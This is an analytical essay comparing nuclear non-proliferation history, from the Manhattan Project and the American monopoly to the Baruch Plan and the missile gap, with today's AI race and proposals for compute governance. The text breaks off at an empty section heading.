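# Nuclear non-proliferation as an analogy for AI races, and the case for a careful developer getting there first

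## Nuclear non-proliferation and frontier AI: the terms of the comparison

People compare artificial intelligence (AI) to nuclear weapons because both could do harm on a vast scale, and because the world has eighty years' experience with nuclear weapons. The technologies themselves have little in common. Two claims about AI depend on the comparison.

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, companies or groups. The non-proliferation claim is that governments can understand and limit the spread of dangerous AI much as they limited the spread of nuclear weapons. On this view, the specialised chips that AI needs are comparable to bomb material, and states could agree on who may hold them and check what the holders do.

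The argument for getting there first assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever anyone else decides. Its supporters conclude that a safety-minded company or state should build it before less careful rivals do and use the head start to reduce the danger.

A person can accept the case for non-proliferation without accepting the case for a careful developer getting there first, and vice versa. They may want chips guarded and oppose any race, or they may favour racing because they think the technology will spread anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security policy for very advanced AI, argues for non-proliferation on the grounds that the great powers once found common ground on keeping bomb material from terrorists, and can find it again by guarding chips, research secrets and trained models.

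### What a bomb needs, and who checks

A nuclear explosion comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A neutron splits an atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further atoms. When enough of the right material, called fissile material, is packed together, this chain reaction runs through it in about a millionth of a second. In practice, the material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace stresses how lucky it is that only two isotopes (varieties of an element that differ in weight) can be used in the core of a weapon, and that one of the two elements does not occur naturally.

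Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are both hard to get. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope a bomb needs, so a bomb-maker has to enrich it, usually in long rows of centrifuges. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) gives the level needed for weapons as over 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from the spent fuel. Knowing how to build a bomb does not remove the need for these materials. Panda notes that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, understood even before their first test that no single "secret" stood between other countries and a weapon. Limiting the bomb's spread therefore came to mean controlling the materials.

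Two institutions do most of that work. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which dates from 1968, contains the promises: states without nuclear weapons undertake never to acquire them, in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and a pledge by the armed states to work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, does the checking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes this division of labour, commitments in one place and verification in another, as a model for AI. (*Superintelligence Strategy* is a little loose here, since the treaty binds states and chiefly aims to stop more of them from arming.)

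The agency's checks, called safeguards, resemble an audit. Inspectors account for the nuclear material inside a state that has renounced nuclear weapons, use seals and cameras to watch it between visits, and look for signs that any is missing. Their work is easier because the material gives off measurable signatures and even tiny traces can expose a hidden plant. Afina and Lewis call the record extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, and concede that in North Korea the agency found the breach but could not reverse it. In 2023 they still counted Iran, "thus far", among the successes. Two years later Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which is some evidence that finding a problem does not settle it.

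### What an AI model needs

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and a recipe for combining them with whatever a user types in. Training is the process of finding the weights. To train a language model, a computer takes a passage of text, uses the model to predict what comes next, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Running a model means using the weights, without changing them, to answer a question or carry out a task.

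Training and running a model both need compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months, while producing a single answer takes a small fraction of that compute. The weights are a very large file, and anyone who copies it and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Some developers allow this by publishing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

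A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable models of its time. Its lead is the time a follower would need to match its current capabilities. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It does not exist, but much of the argument concerns what would happen if it did. The main fear, or for some people the main hope, is that its owner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals. Iskander Rehman, in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, describes a hypothetical "wonder weapon" that overrides an enemy's cyber defences and disables its command systems. He considers this possible, but adds that technologies as broad as electricity took years or decades to spread through economies and armies.

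Nuclear weapons are a confusing guide to the value of AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the value of a first nuclear weapon is all-or-nothing, because even a crude one changes a state's position in the world, while AI's value rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence might make AI's value all-or-nothing too, though they consider the concept unproven.

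### Three nuclear precedents

"The nuclear analogy" covers at least three periods of history, in which people faced different problems and did different things.

The wartime sprint ran from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first test in July 1945. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build a bomb did so because they feared Hitler would have one first. The getting-there-first argument and calls for a national crash programme follow the same reasoning, with a careless company or a hostile state in Germany's place. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to set up a national programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race for advanced AI. The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

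The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It bears on the second half of the argument for getting there first, which concerns what a leader can do with its lead. Backovsky and Bryson, writing for CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade, find these years encouraging. They say America remained the principal nuclear power after it lost the monopoly, and that its policies brought decades of "widely effective global governance". But they pass rather quickly over how long this took. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, nineteen years after the Soviet test, and by then five states had exploded nuclear devices.

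The non-proliferation claim, like most proposals for an "IAEA for AI", draws on the treaty regime after 1968. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have all floated such an agency. By 1968 the leading powers had finished racing to acquire nuclear weapons and were trying, with a good deal of help from countries that had none, to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small.

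Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology also draw on other parts of the nuclear record. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, describes a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Senator Peter Welch drew an analogy between licensing reactors and licensing AI, which concerns civilian power stations rather than bombs. Another comparison is with arms control between countries that already have large arsenals. In September 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna urged Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate limits on AI, with international oversight and controls at data centres, on the arms-control principle of "trust and verify". In an interview reported in El Diario NY's *Ro Khanna pide a Trump y Xi un acuerdo* (2026), he said that winning an AI war would be like winning a nuclear war.

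Khanna and the commission both reason from nuclear history, but Khanna wants a treaty and the commission wants a race. The analogy does not settle their disagreement, because each side relies on the decade that supports its position.

### How to judge an analogy

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten similarities and ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI. The similarities include catastrophic risks, both civilian and military uses, and arms races. The differences include that only AI is general purpose, led by the private sector, often openly available and rapidly getting cheaper. The number of entries on each side would not show how good the comparison is even if it were uneven, and Klyman and Piliero do not rely on it. They base their case on a few differences that they think matter most, above all that AI development is spread over many firms and that software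 is easy to copy.

A better standard is to compare causes. The analogy supports a conclusion about AI to the extent that whatever caused the nuclear outcome is also at work in AI and nothing new would cancel its effect. Even large differences between the two cases don't weaken the analogy if they leave that cause unaffected.

Few states have nuclear weapons, and the usual explanation is largely that nobody can make one without a material that is hard to produce and easy to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds parallels in chips, which are expensive, come through a concentrated supply chain, and could be counted by inspectors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes further and likens training a model to enriching uranium, but notes a mismatch, because chips carry out the process, while data is what gets processed. That would make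 a chip more like a centrifuge than like uranium. This difference probably doesn't matter much, because a government can guard centrifuges too, and the important question is whether anyone can get the product without them.

Another kind of difference, according to the same work, is that nuclear history has "no obvious parallels" to the release of model weights. If a finished model can be shared as a file, restricting the equipment that made it no longer determines who has it, at least among people with enough chips to run it.

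The standard is harder to apply to the getting-there-first argument, because it is less clear which nuclear success anyone wants to repeat. The argument holds only if the lead is long enough to be useful, the leader uses it to work on safety, and there is some way to stop the followers from undoing that work. Each of these is a claim about cause and effect, and the 1940s provide only one case to check them against. Nobody can rerun the Cold War with a different policy, and specialists still dispute its lessons, as Panda points out about deterrence and the consequences of proliferation.

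The non-proliferation regime can also be mistaken for a deliberate design. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, observes that it consisted of the instruments states would agree to, rather than the most fool-proof ones available. Someone who copies those instruments without the politics behind them may fail to reproduce either.

### Vocabulary, warning, licence or template

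Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that scholars use the comparison for more than prediction and copying, the only uses assumed so far. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and followed up their reference lists. Her final set contained 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

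Comparisons between nuclear technology and AI fall into four problem areas. Some study the early development of a transformative technology, when scientists and politicians had to act before anyone understood it. A larger body of work concerns international security and strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, adapts Cold War deterrence, proposing that states could deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. Work on international institutions and agreements often discusses the IAEA, either as a model or as an object of criticism. The newest group, on domestic safety regulation, borrows from reactor safety. For instance, a developer would have to show in advance that its risks stay below a fixed threshold, or report accidents and near misses.

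Across these areas, Hatz finds three uses for the comparison that do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. First, it provides vocabulary for talking precisely about deterrence and stability, including how AI upsets them. Second, it provides warnings. The failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, is a reason for today's negotiators to beware of schemes that a rival could see as locking in someone else's lead. Third, it makes ambitious ideas more legitimate, because statesmen once seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body. Differences between the technologies can also provide warnings. If a nuclear policy worked only because uranium is radioactive, it helps to know that the policy will not work for chips.

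This is a fair reply to critics who think that listing differences is enough to dismiss the analogy. It is weaker as a defence of the analogy in general, because the selection favours writers who already thought the comparison worthwhile. The sample included only works that drew lessons from a nuclear case, so it left out anyone who briefly dismissed the comparison as worthless. Hatz also does not report how many of the 43 works used the analogy in each way, so her "central finding" rests on her own careful reading of the texts.

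Critics answer more directly that policymakers do want a template. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison has apparently prevailed over some fifty others and is now everywhere in government rhetoric. She says in her title that it is steering AI policy off course, but she does not reject it outright, and she uses it to show how much power a few company heads now hold. Klyman and Piliero find the urge to "copy and paste from the nuclear playbook" understandable but expect the copying to fail. Horowitz and Kahn object that work on an IAEA for AI takes officials' time away from existing standards bodies and regulators.

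Describing progress in AI as an arms race may also speed it up. National leaders often make this comparison, and *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, warns that it intensifies the competition and could lead to less safe practices.

The commission's words treat nuclear history as a template for policy, and so does a proposal for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. But a politician who says "Manhattan Project" may have chosen the policy first and the comparison afterwards. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI*, an opinion piece on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to scientific research, makes roughly that accusation. It argues that the rhetoric of a weapons programme covers for an arrangement with private partners on unsettled commercial terms, whereas the original Manhattan Project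 produced a bomb that the government owned, for a war that Congress had declared. If that is right, the comparison serves more to excuse the policy than to guide it, and better history would not change the policy.

Hatz is mostly describing scholars, while the critics are mostly describing officials. A scholar can borrow a concept from 1946 without adopting the rest, but an official who proposes a Manhattan Project for AI is proposing to repeat an arrangement in which the American government ran the bomb programme and could keep it secret or stop it. The government does not have that control over frontier AI and is not its main builder. At a meeting of over 60 specialists that the Federation of American Scientists convened in February 2026, several objected to what the record of the discussion calls a "common Washington habit" of invoking the project.

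## The first atomic race and the American monopoly, 1939 to 1949

The decade from 1939 to 1949 is the closest historical test of getting there first. It covers the wartime race to build the bomb and the American monopoly that followed, so it offers evidence on whether the feared rival was really building one and on what a winner can do with its lead.

### The race with Germany

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He saw that it could lead to a bomb, told few people, and gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), a history written with technologies such as AI in mind, describes how quickly his secrecy stopped mattering. Within about a week of the news of fission getting out in January 1939, three other physicists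 worked out that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilárd asked a team in Paris not to publish its measurements, but it did so that spring. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

Szilárd then turned to President Roosevelt, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote the letter that brought the American government into atomic research. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, argued in a memorandum to the British government that no shelter would protect people against an atomic bomb, so the best reply to a German one was to threaten Germany with another. They thought work should start at once, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb.

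For three years the United States did very little. A badly run committee oversaw the programme, which spent about $15 million. The programme grew only after British scientists showed that a bomb was feasible and one of them, Mark Oliphant, flew to the United States to ask why nobody was answering their report. General Leslie Groves took over in September 1942. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and the programme had cost $1.8 billion by the end of the war, equal to only nine days of American war spending.

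In June 1942, before Groves arrived, Germany's leaders decided against a full bomb programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the labour and materials. German physicists went on experimenting with reactors on a small scale. The two countries therefore raced each other only briefly, and the United States spent over 99 per cent of its bomb money after Germany had decided not to compete.

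Ord nonetheless thinks that racing was reasonable. Germany started its programme early, and its reactor experiments were three months ahead of the American ones in April 1942. It also spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could have afforded a bomb. This is a good defence of the decision made in 1939, but a weaker one of the years after 1942, because the Allies made so little effort to find out what Germany was doing. They repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied its reactor research, but hardly spied on the programme until after the Normandy landings, when American agents rushed ahead of the troops to look for it. As Ord says, this is puzzling, since the case for the whole Allied project depended on what Germany was doing.

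Ignorance of Germany's progress also led the Americans to consider radioactive poisons. In late 1942 they began to worry that the Germans might already have a working reactor and could use its waste to poison Allied food supplies. By the middle of 1943 some of the project's leading scientists were so frightened that they were working out which isotopes would make the best poison. They stopped after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

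Better information would not necessarily have slowed everyone down. A country can relax if it learns it has no rival, but Ord thinks that if the Germans had known in 1942 how large the American effort was about to become, they would very likely have expanded their own instead of giving up.

### Carrying on without Germany

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British team to deter Hitler. According to his obituary in The Independent, he overheard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. He was unhappy but stayed because he couldn't be sure that the Germans would not find a short cut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project long before. He decided, as he put it in an interview in *Joseph Rotblat*, "that my presence there was no longer justified", and went back to England.

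Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, officials accused him of spying and did not allow him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He first explained his reasons publicly about forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985).

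Many of the others stayed because, having come so far, they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would end the war in Asia, and an invasion of Japan might well have killed more people than the bombs did. Officials also wanted to impress the Soviet Union. Szilárd recalled James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, Szilárd and 69 others from the project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on terms it fully understood. Byrnes opposed the petition, and it never reached the President. Groves fired many of the signers.

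In 1944 Germany was no longer a rival in the race for the bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because of the German threat, but only one of them left when it was gone. Anyone who now proposes to race only for as long as a dangerous rival is racing has to explain how they would stop.

### The missile gap

Twelve years later the United States again began to race a rival that was not racing. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November the Gaither Report, which a panel of experts had prepared for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. With that many it could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving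 the United States unable to strike back.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. He remembered colleagues who thought they were literally saving the world and worked at all hours. He did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect the money.

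In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages", but in 1958 he had decided against a build-up. The American build-up went on anyway. Nobody can say exactly how much the overestimate of Soviet missiles sped up the arms race, but five years is a plausible guess, since the Soviet Union began to build missiles in large numbers roughly five years later.

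Secrecy made the error harder to correct in both races. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues what he had concluded, and in the 1950s officials sidelined the Army and Navy analysts who doubted the missile gap. The 1961 estimate was classified above top secret, so most of the people whose work it undermined could not read it. Anyone who speaks today of a race with China has the same difficulty finding out what the other side is doing.

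In these cases people overestimated a rival, but the American monopoly is a large counterexample to the idea that they always do.

### Twenty years or four

Groves thought he could make the monopoly last. Every bomb starts from uranium, so he set out to buy up the ore through a body called the Combined Development Trust. In September 1944 he predicted that the Trust could control 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, and in December 1945 he claimed it controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to govern atomic energy, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) attribute much of his confidence about the Soviet Union to this policy. From November 1945 onwards he usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took only four.

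The ore policy failed because uranium is fairly common. The trust could control the rich deposits, but poorer ore was plentiful, and Groves was wrong to think that Soviet industry was too backward to use it. Soviet troops also captured uranium in Germany, which brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. The safeguards that later worked apply to states that have agreed to inspection, and the Soviet Union had made no such agreement when Groves tried to deny it uranium.

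Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, gave a more accurate estimate in September 1944, when they advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves's view prevailed because he controlled the secrets. He could tell his critics that they did not know what he knew, and few people could examine the reasoning behind his estimate because the ore policy was itself secret. Officials became so confident that many opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests, and one set of war plans assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The public made the opposite mistake, and by October 1947 about 60 per cent of Americans in one survey thought that Russia was already making bombs in quantity.

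Espionage explains some of the Soviet speed. In 1943 spies told Moscow that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, later passed on a detailed description of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. One Soviet participant said the spies supplied 10,000 typewritten pages in total. Ord reports that historians often credit them with saving one or two years. By that estimate, the Soviet Union would have had its bomb in 1950 or 1951 without them, and Groves would have been wrong by about fourteen years instead of sixteen.

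The United States gave away some of its advantage. Until August 1945, any government thinking of building a bomb had to worry that it might spend a fortune and get nothing. Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. A few days later the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of the project that Groves supported partly because it would set limits on what scientists could discuss in public. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Zaidi and Dafoe call it especially helpful to the Soviet project, while Ord thinks it mostly confirmed what spies had already reported. The proof from Hiroshima was probably worth more than the report or the spying, and the United States could not have kept it secret after using the weapon.

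### Proposals to strike while the lead lasted

Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed in 1949 that America threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with a reputation for pacifism, called for the United States to threaten war. One listener recalled him arguing for an actual nuclear attack, on the grounds that a later war between two nuclear powers would be infinitely worse.

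The United States lacked the means to do this with any confidence. It had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in 1948. In January 1946, military planners drew up a plan to attack seventeen Soviet cities with 196 bombs, because they had not been told how few existed. Truman was shocked when he learned the number in 1947. The planners also did not know where to aim, because they had little intelligence about Soviet atomic sites, which were scattered over a large country.

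A strike would probably have started a general war, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe. It still had 175 divisions after demobilising. The American public was tired of fighting and wanted its soldiers home. Many officials also believed that alliances and economic aid would contain the Soviet Union without a war. (Zaidi and Dafoe give rough estimates of millions of Soviet deaths and at least hundreds of thousands among America's allies, but admit that they have no clear source for them.)

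Confidence also played a part, since policymakers who expected to stay ahead for twenty years saw no reason to attack right away. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a strike might have become a realistic option if policymakers had taken a more alarming view of Soviet progress and known where the plants were. Accurate intelligence might have calmed the Americans in 1943 but helped to start a war in 1948, so it may not always make races safer.

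Support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. The American monopoly on the most destructive weapon yet made did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, or even help it much in negotiations. Byrnes had expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union more accommodating, and turned to international control in late 1945 after finding that it did not.

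### The offer to give up the bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had wanted to give up the lead in exchange for an agreement before the bomb existed. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling it. Churchill refused. Ord believes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, while Zaidi and Dafoe find that he mainly left Roosevelt wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. With hindsight, telling Stalin would have given away little, since his spies were already informing him about the project.

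The most detailed American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, came in March 1946. It was named after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, but Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, did most of the drafting. He and his fellow consultants did not believe that inspections alone could stop a state from building bombs, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every activity with a military use. Countries could keep civilian power stations and research, under licence and inspection. The authority would spread its plants among nations so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

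The United States would hand over its secrets and plants in stages, and its bombs only at the end. The consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and they did not say whether the authority would destroy the existing ones or keep them. They also relied on the hope that adding another isotope to reactor fuel would make it useless for weapons but still fit for power stations. They conceded that a determined state could undo this. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and it has not worked out since.

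Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and the version he presented to the United Nations in June 1946 was harder on the Soviet Union. It left mining and refining largely to private industry, provided for swift punishment of violators, and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters. It also required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, America's ignorance of its progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. The United States could then have withdrawn with the information and kept all its bombs.

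Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered within days with a plan that put disarmament first. All states would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. In December, ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

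Soviet leaders had good-faith reasons to refuse. Inspectors would have located their atomic plants, and with American generals arguing for preventive war, they could reasonably fear that this might lead to an attack. They also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority, and they could see that America would keep making bombs for most of the transition. But a fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945, and he firmly opposed foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

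Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, each perhaps sufficient on its own, and that better diplomacy would not have saved it. The most general reason is that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Historians know less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, as Zaidi and Dafoe warn, but Stalin's choices fit their account.

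The Americans were not very committed to the plan either. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to large concessions because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Groves's twenty-year estimate therefore hurt the negotiations as well. A government that overestimates its lead will ask too much for giving it up, and will have much less to offer by the time it learns how short the lead really is. Los Alamos National Laboratory still credits the Baruch Plan with a legacy in nuclear safeguards, but the International Atomic Energy Agency came eleven years later, with far weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

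### Ord's lesson about safety work

Ord argues from the record of Soviet spying that AI developers should work on safety while they make systems more powerful, rather than leave it until just before they reach general intelligence, as some people have suggested. Even with security as strict as that of Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would therefore be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety.

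Ord's conclusion seems right, but the history of the bomb supports it less directly than he suggests. The Soviet Union learned about the plutonium route in 1943 but did not have a bomb until 1949, because it also needed uranium, reactors and factories. These were expensive to build, and construction took about two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money. Ord's argument for a short lead holds only if a rival can use a leaked idea quickly. Whether that is true of AI depends partly on what a thief can do with stolen model weights.

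The Manhattan Project did do one important piece of safety work early. In the summer of 1942, three years before the first test, Edward Teller, one of its physicists, noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything the Earth had known, and might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that would burn up the planet. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. Teller and his colleagues did the calculations immediately and concluded that such a reaction could not happen.

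They were right, but Ord is not sure that they had checked well enough. A small group did the work in secret, without outside reviewers, and its members had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He thinks the project should have asked a second team to analyse the problem independently, and another to make the best case for stopping. In 1954 scientists from Los Alamos calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield five megatons. It yielded about three times that, because one isotope of lithium in the fuel, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, added to the explosion.

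### One monopoly

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the whole episode as a single observation. One large shock could have changed how it ended. If Stalin had died in 1945, for example, one historian thinks more accommodating successors might have come to power. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend learning from how people made their decisions, and giving less weight to the fact that control failed. Ord similarly warns against fitting expectations too closely to this case, and suggests looking at others, such as radar and the sequencing of the human genome.

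There is more evidence than this implies about what it takes to build a bomb, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one and their programmes can be compared. The missile gap is likewise a second example of an imaginary race. But only one country has ever had a nuclear monopoly, and it had just won a world war and faced a rival with a very large army. Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference that may matter more for AI. Once a country is sure it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, further weapons add little, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. A leader in AI might therefore gain more by staying ahead than the United States did, and its rivals would have more to fear.

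The four years between the American and Soviet tests are an especially poor guide to how long a lead in AI would last. The length of that gap depended on captured uranium, on Fuchs and the other spies, and on a Soviet government willing to spend heavily on the bomb while its country was still in ruins. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one.

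## Whether AI development is a race

The United States has twice raced against a rival that was not competing, first Germany and then the Soviet Union. The claim that America and China are racing to superintelligence could therefore be wrong even if many well-placed people believe it. The claim is also vague, because people use "race" for several kinds of competition that are dangerous in different ways.

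### Arms races, technology races and markets

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons they already know how to make, as the Americans and Soviets did with missiles in the 1960s. Such a race has no finishing line, and its main dangers are war and wasted money.

In a technology race, rivals compete to be the first to develop a new technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, point out that the development work itself can cause accidents. An accidental anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory killed scores of people in Sverdlovsk. A state can reduce this risk by working more slowly and carefully, but it may then lose the race.

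Ordinary commercial competition also rewards speed, but a company that comes second can usually still sell its product and try again. A country that comes second in developing a decisive weapon may not get another chance. The severity of losing is probably the most important difference between a technology race and a market, and every formal model of AI racing includes a number for it.

AI development has elements of all three. Armies are adopting AI, companies sell it, and some of those companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the thinking people do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, who all have different incentives. It mentions that Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, pushed the company's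 AI staff to work sixty-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. That is good evidence that Google is racing, but it isn't evidence about whether the Chinese government is.

### Whether China is racing

There is plenty of evidence that influential Americans believe in a race with China, or want one. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Perry World House's collection of expert papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), starts from the expectation that the race between the two countries "is likely to intensify".

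Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China has joined the race. They do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They also do not think that China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes in a book chapter on the rhetoric of the AI race that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

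Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from a contest and exaggerated a foreign threat. This is a good reason to distrust the companies' account, but it does not show that the account is false, since people who stand to gain from a threat are sometimes right about it.

Some evidence does suggest that China is in a race to build advanced AI. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used his announcement to argue that an American moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. But Wu's plans resemble those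 of American companies. They show that a large Chinese firm wants superintelligence, and are weaker evidence that the Chinese state has made it a national goal.

Chinese leaders' public statements are hard to interpret. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, and adds that a layperson can hardly know what to make of this. A government could also race in secret, as the Soviet Union did in the 1940s, but this would be harder today if superintelligence needs data centres on anything like the present scale. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think such a project would probably be impossible to hide. If they are right, the lack of visible signs of a project in China is stronger evidence that none exists than it would have been in 1945.

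The American government has not raced very consistently either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip exports, and it now allows Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful chip, to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in a winner-takes-all contest would be unlikely to let its rival buy such chips.

On this evidence, some companies are clearly in a technology race, and the United States and China are clearly commercial and military competitors. The evidence that the two governments are racing to build superintelligence is much weaker. American politicians have announced such a race and partly acted on it, but China may not be taking part. A race could still develop, because Chinese leaders who hear often enough that America is racing may decide that they have to race too.

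### The three dangers

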